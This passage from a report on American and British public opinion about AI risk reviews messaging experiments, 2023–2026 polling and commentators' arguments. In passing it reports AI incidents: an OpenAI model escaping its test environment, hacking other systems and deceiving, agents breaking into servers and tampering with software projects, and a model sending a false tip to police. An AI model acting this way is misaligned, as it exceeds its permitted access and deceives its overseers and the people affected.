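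If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary. The forecasts may have had smaller effects that the experiment missed. Most of the policies were also responses to unemployment, so people might react differently if asked about safety testing or an off switch.

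Making a risk feel closer can change policy views on some topics. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people write stories, with an AI system's help, about a future event affecting their own lives. The events were cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, so the study did not test AI risk. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the danger feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for related policies rose less for science funding (0.16) than for satellite security (0.54). The researchers had expected a larger change on satellites because the topic is less polarizing. They also measured policy views with more questions in the satellite experiment, which may explain part of the gap.

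Messages about AI's economic effects can also change how many people want the government to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement increased this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6.

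All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, which makes the effects on specific policies harder to interpret. Reading about AI and automation may be enough to make people favor government action. This may help explain why Menon and Zhang found no effect, since they asked about specific policies rather than whether politicians should intervene at all.

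Battiston and colleagues also measured behavior. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign one of three petitions about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed.

### Machines that outperform or disobey people

Before chatbots became common, psychologists studied whether people feel threatened by robots that are better than humans. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video. It included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, a very humanlike robot with skin, hair and clothes, or NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine.

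Half the participants heard that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that the robots could do these tasks. Everyone then rated robots in general.

| Average rating | Geminoid, outperforms humans | Geminoid, no comparison | NAO, outperforms humans | NAO, no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to jobs, safety and resources, 1 to 7 | 4.88 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.49 |
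| Threat to human identity, 1 to 7 | 4.56 | 3.87 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| Support for robotics research, 1 to 10 | 5.12 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 5.21 |

Hearing that robots outperform humans increased both kinds of threat by more than half a point among people who saw Geminoid. It had no clear effect among those who saw the more machinelike NAO, and it made no difference on average across the two robots. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may assume a more machinelike robot is under human control, but they didn't test this. It is also unclear whether a chatbot is more like Geminoid or NAO, since it talks like a person but has no body.

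Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied whether robots had to obey humans instead of whether they outperformed them. Americans watched a video of robots that were supposedly either autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or only able to follow them. Those who saw the autonomous robots considered robots in general more threatening to jobs, safety and human identity, and were more opposed to robotics research.

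These results fit the idea that perceived danger depends on AI's perceived capability multiplied by the share of it that people think is uncontrolled. Suppose a person's estimate of AI's capability doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Her perceived danger rises from 0.02 to 0.04 if she thinks humans control 95% of that capability, but from 0.2 to 0.4 if she thinks they control half. A message about AI's power may therefore do little to raise perceived danger among people who trust AI's makers to control it.

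In four more recent experiments, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), autonomy similarly made AI seem more harmful, but it did not increase policy support. Yet people who saw AI as more harmful also tended to favor more caution, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. A general worry about AI could produce both views. The effect on policy may also have been too small to detect. If a message increases perceived harm by 0.2 standard deviations and half of that carries over to policy, support will rise by only 0.1 standard deviations.

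### Which messages persuade people

Campaigners also test messages, usually to find out what will make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on six themes in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the ones that would most and least motivate them to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

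This is a ranking, so it doesn't show how far any message changes people's minds. A message about extinction could come last and still make readers more worried. None of the six themes was AI's unreliability. The closest message may have been about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. That message did so badly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme.

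Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July 2026, the script cited warnings by the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and Engagious reports that many were horrified and no longer found catastrophic risks implausible.

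This supports the alarming reading, at least for unintended actions that require skill, but it provides much less evidence about plain errors. The comparison between the two months is also weak. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, doesn't report how many took part, and changed other parts of the script, for example by openly acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

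The July participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. People may therefore still want rules even if a message fails to make them afraid of powerful AI.

Other tests report large effects but lack a good comparison. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. People who are asked whether persuasive material has changed their minds can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes to hear.

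*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The estimate rose for 60% of those who had heard only a little about the topic, but for none of the ten self-described experts. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares helped write the study. Kestin and Soares note that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates afterward.

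### Comparing the two messages directly

Survey answers suggest that the two fears go together. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of how people's answers to different questions depend on one another. It estimated that 56% of people who strongly agreed with a statement about AI and false information also strongly agreed that AI is uncontrollable, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed with the first statement.

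Like the correlations in the Clearer Thinking survey, this link is evidence against the idea that the fears cancel out, but it may partly reflect some people's habit of choosing the ends of every scale. Strong agreement that AI is uncontrollable was more common among people who strongly agreed (50%) or strongly disagreed (44%) with another statement, about AI and humans, than among those in between (26%).

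An experiment could test whether one fear affects the other by telling some people that AI is unreliable and others that it is too powerful. A search found no experiment that compares the two messages, though one may exist. The closest test of the first message is *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), a pilot study in which about 20 students learned about ChatGPT's limits by working with it. Afterward, they saw AI as less of a threat to jobs, safety and human identity. Their average agreement that AI causes job losses fell from 4.6 to 3.3, although their belief that AI will not replace workers did not change. This gives some support to the idea that people fear AI's power less when they learn it is unreliable, but the group was very small and the lesson may have changed more than the students' view of AI's reliability.

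A direct comparison would need to randomly assign participants to read about AI's errors, its growing power, both, or a neutral text about AI. The texts should have the same length and source and describe the same AI system. Afterward, participants would rate their fear of errors, fear of powerful AI, AI's capability, how well humans control it, and their support for specific safety rules. The explanations of how people reconcile the two fears predict different results.

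| If this explanation is right | Reading about errors should affect fear of powerful AI like this |
|---|---|
| The fears cancel out | It falls |
| People see errors and loss of control as separate harms | It doesn't change |
| Errors make powerful AI more dangerous | It rises, especially among people who also read about AI's power |
| Both fears come from distrust of companies | It rises if the company hid the errors, but not if it disclosed them promptly |
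| People expect errors now and power later | It falls for the next few years, but barely changes for the next twenty |

To test the fourth explanation, researchers would also have to vary how the company behaved. To test the last, they would have to ask about both periods.

The researchers could measure whether the messages strengthen or weaken each other with *I* = (*B* − *P*) − (*E* − *N*). *B* is the average fear of powerful AI among people who read both messages, *P* among those who read only the one about power, *E* among those who read only the one about errors, and *N* among those who read the neutral text. A positive *I* means that reading about errors raises this fear more, or lowers it less, in people who have also read about AI's power. A study would need about 3,100 participants in total for an 80% chance of detecting an *I* of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 12,500 for an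 *I* of 0.1, so small studies would probably miss effects of this size.

Ceiling effects would make the results harder to interpret, because people who are already very worried can't report much more worry. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing AI's extinction risk should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise, and it reached 96% afterward. Strong agreement had more room and rose from 73% to 85%.

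A ceiling can even make one fear appear to crowd out the other. Suppose fear averages 5.5 out of 7 after the neutral text, and each message alone raises it to 6.5. The group that reads both can't average above 7, so *I* is at most −0.5, even if neither message weakened the other's effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues used scales from 0 to 100 to reduce this problem in their satellite experiment. Asking for the probability of a catastrophe would also leave most people room to give a higher answer.

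Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. Five headlines about extinction make the topic fairly obvious, which could have inflated the effect on existential fears in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Such guessing is less likely to explain why other worries didn't consistently fall, since few participants would guess that the researchers were testing whether the headlines distracted people from those worries. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared their stories with another persuasive text on the same topic, so that both groups had similar clues about the study's purpose. Measuring real behavior, such as signing a petition, also helps.

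Little of this research shows how long the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi don't report questioning participants again, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey can't track how individuals' views change. A worry that fades within a week probably won't influence a vote, so researchers making a direct comparison should question the same people again after a month or more.

Reading a few headlines is also very different from following months of news. By 2024, most participants, including those in the control groups, would have had many chances to hear warnings about AI, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more information. That effect could be small even if earlier news had changed many people's minds. The larger changes among newcomers at the Harvard talk fit this explanation, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that their stories tended to have more effect on people who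 knew less about the topic. On the other hand, experiments make people read messages they might skip at home. Researchers could get closer to ordinary life by sending participants real news about AI's errors, its power or both each week for several months, and recording which stories they open.

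## Whether opinion moved after AI incidents and warnings

Between August and October 2026, Americans saw months of real headlines about AI incidents and warnings, whereas experiments can show people only a few. OpenAI twice paused part of its work, company leaders called for AI development to slow down, and several reports described AI agents doing things their makers had not intended. Fear of powerful AI should have risen if most people took such failures as warnings, and fallen or at least stopped growing if most took them as signs of weakness.

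Pollsters can only tell whether opinion moved if they asked the same question before and after the incidents and warnings. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. Several of the most striking figures from September 2026 come from questions with no known earlier results, so they can't show a change.

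### Events and polls, August to October 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI paused work again from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

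Between the two pauses, even leaders of companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. President Trump objected that a slowdown would give China an advantage. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

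In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an account of a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions on real websites, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Date in 2026 | AI news | Polls |
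|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training | |
| Mid-September | Company leaders call for a slowdown | |
| September 18 | Subscribers sue four AI companies | CBS News publishes its poll |
| September 18–21 | | Economist/YouGov interviews |
| September 20 – October 1 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | |
| September 24–28 | | AP-NORC interviews |
| September 30 | | Quinnipiac University publishes its poll |
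| October | The UK AI Security Institute reports on its July test | |
| October 9 | Anthropic discloses unintended actions on real websites | |

All of these polls ended before the October disclosures, so they can't show how people reacted to the UK test or the Philadelphia tip. The AP-NORC results appeared on October 8, but the interviews had ended ten days earlier. At most, the polls can show the combined effect of the August pause, the September warnings, and incidents that were already public, such as the one in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems.

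For public opinion, the date that matters is when an event is reported, which can be much later than when it happened. The UK test and the Philadelphia tip both took place in July, but nobody outside a small circle could have reacted to them before October.

### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

The best series for tracking whether opinion moved began in April 2023, when YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth." The table combines those who were very and somewhat concerned, and includes two other questions that YouGov has repeated.

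| Interviews | Concerned about AI ending the human race | Expect negative effects on society | Little or no trust in AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% | – | – |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% | – | – |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 36% | 34% | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% | 43% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% | 47% | 50% |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 45% | 46% | 45% |

The first row comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which surveyed 20,810 adults, and the second from a YouGov survey of 1,989 people. MarketingProfs reports the extinction figure for late 2024. The other figures for 2024 and 2025 come from YouGov (2025), and those for 2026 come from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

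Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose almost back to its earlier level. The recovery was under way more than a year before the events of August 2026. Each of the later surveys had about 1,100 respondents, so a difference between two of them is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds roughly five or six points. The rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 was nine points.

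The high level of concern in YouGov's first survey may reflect a warning. In late March 2023, days before that survey, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed a widely reported open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. If the letter raised concern, the effect was gone by the end of 2024. The cause of the early peak is uncertain, because YouGov has no data from before the letter and ChatGPT was also new at the time.

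The table also allows a rough comparison of the two fears. Between March and June 2025 both rose, concern about extinction by six points and distrust of AI's accuracy by seven. If one fear cancelled the other, one would have fallen as the other rose. Over the next nine months, distrust of accuracy fell five points and concern about extinction rose two, but changes of that size could easily be due to chance.

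The extinction question was worded identically in the 2023 and 2026 surveys, but the surveys differed in other ways. In 2026 it came at the end of a long series of questions about AI, after items on deepfakes, harmful weapons, machine consciousness and the military use of deadly force, which may have made respondents gloomier. The 2026 survey also covered only adult citizens, while the 2023 surveys covered all adults. More people were unsure in 2026 (18%) than in April 2023 (13%). Among those who gave an opinion, the share concerned was practically unchanged, at 53% in April 2023 and 54% in 2026.

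### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

Although the total was stable, concern rose among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Liberals made up 27% of the weighted sample in a May 2026 poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026). If that share is about right for the country, the 19-point rise among liberals would add about five points to the national figure, and the one-point fall among conservatives would take away less than half a point. Yet the national figure in April 2026 was one point lower than in April 2023 and only two points higher than in November 2023. So some of the liberals' rise probably came after April 2026, or else concern fell among moderates and people who don't identify with any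 ideology. Sampling error could also explain part of the mismatch.

Given the timing, the summer's news could therefore have had an effect, but incidents alone don't easily explain the pattern. Conservatives had access to the same facts about AI agents as liberals. If those facts had alarmed people regardless of politics, both groups should have shown some rise.

A change in who seems to support AI fits the evidence better. It would also explain the Rutgers surveys, in which the two parties switched places while overall confidence in AI barely changed. By September 2026 a Republican president was publicly opposing a slowdown, which gave liberals who distrust him a reason to take the danger more seriously and conservatives who trust him a reason not to. This supports the view that people's fears of AI depend partly on their opinion of the people in charge of it.

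Other polls suggest that the partisan gap widened during 2026, though the evidence is mixed. In a poll from May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll in late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought this. But the two pollsters use different panels, and a Quinnipiac University poll in March had already found a 21-point gap between the parties in the share who were "very concerned" about AI. The size of the gap may therefore depend more on the question asked than on when the poll was taken.

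### Quinnipiac's question about daily life

Quinnipiac University provides the closest comparison across the summer, having asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March, up 11 points from April 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 53% in September. That two-point fall is well within sampling error, so opinion on this question does not seem to have moved.

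The share expecting more harm grew by about a point a month between April 2025 and March 2026, then stopped growing during the months when AI incidents and warnings were in the news. Had the earlier rise continued, the share would have reached about 61% by September, eight points above the actual figure, though opinion rarely moves in a straight line for long.

Opinion on other questions had also shifted before August. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Part of the increase came from people making up their minds, since the share with no answer fell from 15% to 9%. On the broadest measure, by contrast, Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, roughly the same share as in 2023.

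The result on Quinnipiac's question rose nine points between April 2025 and September 2026. The summer's events cannot explain the rise, because all of it had taken place by March 2026.

### The pace of AI development

News coverage in October highlighted the AP-NORC finding that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Several pollsters had asked about this earlier in the year, and their results don't suggest a rise.

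| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew's headline number was nearly the same as the one AP-NORC found seven months later, but one in six of Pew's respondents were unsure, while AP-NORC's published answers leave almost no room for undecided people. If some of Pew's unsure respondents had picked a side, its figure would probably have been higher than AP-NORC's.

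In its May 9 to 11 poll, YouGov found that 69% of Independents thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later it asked what it called a similar question, and the share was 59% (YouGov, 2026). Another 19% of Independents called the pace about right, and about a fifth were undecided or thought it too slow. The first poll had no undecided group. The answer options explain the ten-point fall better than a change of mind does, since it happened within three weeks during a spring without much reassuring news.

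These polls can't rule out a small change in either direction. They do show that the 64% is not evidence of growing alarm.

### September polls with nothing to compare them with

Some of the September coverage described a change in opinion that its figures couldn't establish. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, connected a Politico poll to the AI leaders' warnings. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) reports the poll's figure on extinction risk as 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, apparently in the same poll.

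Someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified, and one poll can't show that people are more afraid than before, even when compared with a different pollster's earlier question. In Jain's poll, which ended on June 3, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. The large gap between 27% and 63% doesn't establish that fear rose over the summer. People who put the chance of extinction at one in ten could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely, so the same public could have produced both figures on the same day.

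The same limitation applies to Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival and to the CBS News finding that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In May, CBS News (2026) had found that most Americans, young and old, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which is different from fearing AI that acts on its own.

The Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21 is more suggestive. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. But this poll covered 1,401 registered voters (YouGov, 2026), whereas the poll from May 29 to June 1 covered 1,604 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026). Registered voters tend to be older and to follow politics more closely than other adults,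 so comparing the two polls mixes any real change in opinion with a change in who answered.

Britain had a similar burst of interest. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings about AI in September 2026. The growing worry was already visible within days of the warnings, so it may well have begun before them. On September 10, YouGov had also asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). This question is somewhat less ambiguous than one about how "concerned" people are, because respondents judge whether the outcome could happen. If YouGov repeats it, it should measure the fear of overcapability more clearly than the American question does.

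### Why one measure moved and another did not

Liberals' concern about extinction rose by 19 points over more than three years, while Quinnipiac's measure of harm in daily life stayed flat over six months. The difference in periods probably explains part of the contrast, since Quinnipiac's measure also rose over the longer period from April 2025.

The subject of the questions also matters. AI agents that broke into servers or tampered with software projects had no visible effect on most people's routines, so someone could read about such an incident, become more worried about losing control of AI, and still give the same answer about day-to-day life. YouGov's April survey shows that people distinguish AI's effects on society from its effects on their own lives: 46% expected negative effects on society, but only 28% expected them on their own lives. Similarly, 61% thought AI would affect society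 a lot, compared with 19% for their own lives.

Many people also never hear about an incident. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment. If 30% of the public heard about an incident, and the share of that group who fear losing control of AI rose by ten points, the national figure would rise by only three points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. People who follow the news could therefore react strongly even when polls show no national change.

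The three people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed for their report on the AP-NORC poll illustrate this. A truck driver in Minnesota was mainly concerned about job losses, and he brought up the film *Terminator* when he talked about losing control. A teacher in Utah talked about children and privacy, and a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico worried that AI would make people lazy. None of their published comments mentions a real AI incident. Three people are not a representative sample of the country, but their worries closely resemble those that people reported to Civiqs and Pew Research Center in 2025, before any of these events.

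People who pay the most attention to AI may differ from the general public. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Learning about AI may make people more afraid, or frightened people may read more about it. Either way, well-informed people are most likely to notice new incidents, so pollsters who want to measure a reaction should report this group's answers separately.

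Some of the movement in these series is also noise. The share of Americans expecting AI to have positive effects on society was 26% in January 2026, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and 31% in April. No obvious good news explains the difference, and sampling error could account for nearly all of it. A five-point drop between August and October would have looked like a reaction to the incidents.

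### Incidents or warnings

Even a clear rise in September would not show what caused it. Incidents and warnings were both in the news that month, and many people would have heard of the incidents through someone's warning about them. People can decide for themselves whether an incident reveals weakness or danger, but a warning from the head of an AI company already includes the conclusion that AI is becoming dangerously powerful.

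In the Engagious focus groups, warnings by AI company leaders persuaded liberals more than conservatives, while the account of the OpenAI incident alarmed many participants. If that difference is real, warnings should raise concern mainly among liberals, and incidents should raise it in both groups. YouGov found a large rise among liberals and none among conservatives, which looks more like an effect of warnings, or of politics, than of incidents.

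This inference is weak because the two Engagious scripts differed in other ways, and YouGov's figures cover more than three years, mostly before both the warnings and the incidents. Focus group participants also heard a full account of the incident, while a conservative at home may have seen only a headline or nothing at all.

Pollsters could separate the effects of incidents and warnings more directly by asking people which ones they had heard about. But people who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with, so it would be better to survey the same people before and after. Researchers could then compare how opinions changed among those who heard about an incident, those who heard only warnings, and those who heard neither.

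The Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) summer survey provides a baseline because it ran from June 16 to July 19, before the August pause, the September warnings and the October disclosures. If the center asks the same people the same questions again, it could show how individuals' views changed, and whether those who worried most about AI's errors became more or less afraid of its power.

### Interviews just before and just after an event

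Researchers sometimes get a better comparison when something unexpected happens while a survey is in progress. They can compare people who answered before the event with people who answered after it and could have heard about it. If chance determined who answered on which day, the event works almost like random assignment. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) sets out what this method requires and how it can go wrong.

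The estimated effect of the event is the share of people who are afraid among those interviewed after it, minus the share among those interviewed before it. This estimate can be wrong if the people interviewed later differ from those interviewed earlier, or if something other than the event changed in the meantime.

Early and late survey respondents often differ, because keen panel members answer an online survey in the first few hours, while busy people need reminders. Political differences between them can create a false effect. Suppose a survey contains only liberals and conservatives, and 61% of the liberals and 44% of the conservatives fear extinction. If liberals make up 30% of the people interviewed before an event and 50% of those interviewed after it, fear will appear to rise from 49% to 52.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can compare the two groups' age, education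 and politics and adjust for the differences they find, but they can't adjust for differences they didn't measure.

Researchers must choose how many days of interviews to include on each side of the event. One day leaves little time for other news to interfere, but there may be very few interviews. Two weeks gives more precise results, but also gives other events more time to affect opinion. Researchers therefore usually try several windows. They can also check the comparison by testing for an effect on an earlier date, when there should be none, or on questions that the event shouldn't influence. If news about an AI agent seems to change people's opinion of a trade dispute, the comparison is flawed.

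The September warnings are poorly suited to this method because they built up over days, so no single moment separates people who had heard them from people who hadn't. October 9 would be much better, because Anthropic's disclosure and the first reports of the Philadelphia tip came on the same day and few people could have expected them. A survey conducted from, say, October 5 to 14 could compare answers from before and after that day. But it would measure the reaction to all of the day's news, which included a plain error, an unintended action and a company's slow response.

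No published study appears to have applied this method to the AI events of 2026. One obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in an opinion that about half the public holds, researchers need to interview about 1,570 people before the event and as many after it. For a ten-point change, they need about 390 in each group. Many national polls interview 1,000 to 2,000 people in total over three or four days, so they could detect only a large change.

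The Annenberg survey interviewed its sample in two batches, 652 people from June 16 to 28 and 668 people from July 7 to 19, which would have allowed a before-and-after comparison if a major incident had occurred in the first days of July. But each batch had a margin of error of nearly five points, so the two results would have had to differ by about seven points to be distinguishable from chance. A survey designed to detect changes in opinion after incidents would need larger batches or daily interviews throughout the year.

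### What happened after the Uber crash

In an older case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on March 18, 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. AAA, the American motoring organization, had asked drivers a few months earlier whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and it repeated the question in April.

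Fear had been falling during 2017. It rose clearly after the crash, especially among millennials, who had been more open to the technology than older drivers. In AAA's next survey, in early 2019, fear was still close to its level just after the crash and well above where it had been before, so the change lasted at least most of a year.

Investigators of the crash found that the software detected Herzberg but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. AAA asked people to imagine *riding* in a self-driving car, and an incompetent car is dangerous to its passengers. Anyone who took the reassuring view that such cars were too primitive to spread would still have had reason to fear riding in one. AAA's surveys are good evidence that a fatal error raises the fear of incompetence, but they don't show whether anyone became more or less afraid of more powerful AI.

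Five days after Herzberg's death, a driver died in California in a Tesla that was using its driver-assistance system, so AAA measured the reaction to at least two crashes and the debate that followed. The surveys also questioned different people each time, several months apart, so they share some of the weaknesses of the 2026 polls. The case is still stronger than the one from the 2026 polls because the change reversed the earlier trend. Concern about AI was already rising before the 2026 incidents, so a further rise would be much harder to attribute to them.

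### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Opinion on nuclear power shows how much public reactions can vary in how long they last. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in Japan led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within days, a Pew Research Center poll found that Americans supported expanding nuclear power less than they had the previous autumn.

Gallup, by contrast, had asked its yearly question about nuclear energy the week before the accident. When it repeated the question in March 2012, support was unchanged. Most likely, many Americans reacted at first and then returned to their earlier opinion within the year. But the two pollsters asked different questions, so Gallup's measure might not have moved much even in the first week.

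The reaction grew in Japan, where more people wanted to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power a year after the accident than in the weeks following it. Polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* did not find more people in favor of restarting reactors than against until 2023. Japanese people had constant reminders of the accident, including evacuated towns, contaminated land, shut reactors and arguments over restarting them, while Americans mostly saw it on television.

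For most of the public, the AI incidents of 2026 were more like Fukushima as Americans experienced it. They happened elsewhere and caused no known deaths, and the companies had closed most of the cases before the public heard of them. That suggests any reaction would fade within months unless new incidents kept it going. But most Americans had known about nuclear power for decades by 2011, while many people were still forming their views of AI agents in 2026, so the impression these incidents left may last longer.

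### Polls since October

Asking the September questions again in November or later would show whether any increase in fear lasted, but no published November poll appears to have repeated the ones about extinction, human survival or AI acting on its own.

YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether opinion moved after the autumn's news. It put a long-running question to Americans on November 5. In April, 46% of YouGov's respondents had expected negative effects and 31% positive ones. A much higher negative share in November would fit a lasting reaction to the news and a gradual rise over seven months equally well. Distinguishing between them would take readings from late September and November. Even these would reveal little about whether people had become more afraid of losing control, because the question covers everything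 from jobs to deepfakes.

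## How commentators and campaigners use AI failures

People often hear about an AI failure from someone using it to make a point. A columnist may cite a chatbot's blunder as proof that AI is overrated, while a campaigner may argue that an agent's break-in shows its makers are losing control. People can use these ready-made arguments to reconcile their fear that AI is incompetent with their fear that it is too capable.

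### AI that doesn't work

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, argued that weak AI is the real danger. University of Washington's *UW CSE’s Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future* (2015) quotes him as saying that the problem with machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." On this view, harm comes from relying on systems that lack common sense. Domingos and his colleague Dan Weld also thought that AI could take some jobs, and that a far more general AI, which they considered a long way off, would need safeguards.

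*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which technology sold as AI or data-driven failed and caused harm. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition trial despite a reported error rate of 100%.

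"The Fallacy of AI Functionality", a 2022 paper, sorts AI failures into four groups: tasks that no AI could do, such as detecting criminality from a face; engineering mistakes; problems that appear after release; and false claims about what a product can do. The paper argues that critics of AI often assume it works as readily as its sellers do. Audits of hiring software, for example, tend to check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely test whether it can identify good workers.

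In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly treat "AI" as a marketing label for a range of different products, and think that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both exaggerate what the technology can do.

The Michigan case alone shows that an AI system can do serious damage without being powerful, so a failure is a poor reason to feel safe. Raji and colleagues went further, calling worries about losing control of AI "extremely premature." They reasoned that AI must work before it can work too well, and that people who worry about this presume the industry can make AI carry out any objective it is given. But campaigners who fear loss of control usually think developers *can't* reliably make AI do what they want, and that this will matter more as AI becomes more capable.

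The evidence is also dated. Most of the 283 incidents predate today's chatbots and agents, and Raji and colleagues thought it uncontroversial that loss of control was far off. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organizations' computers. These were real losses of control, though brief and limited.

### Failures as false comfort

*The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a December 2024 Platformer article by the journalist Casey Newton, attacked the habit of taking comfort in AI's mistakes. Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous." The first group, he wrote, were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers improved what AI could do at its best.

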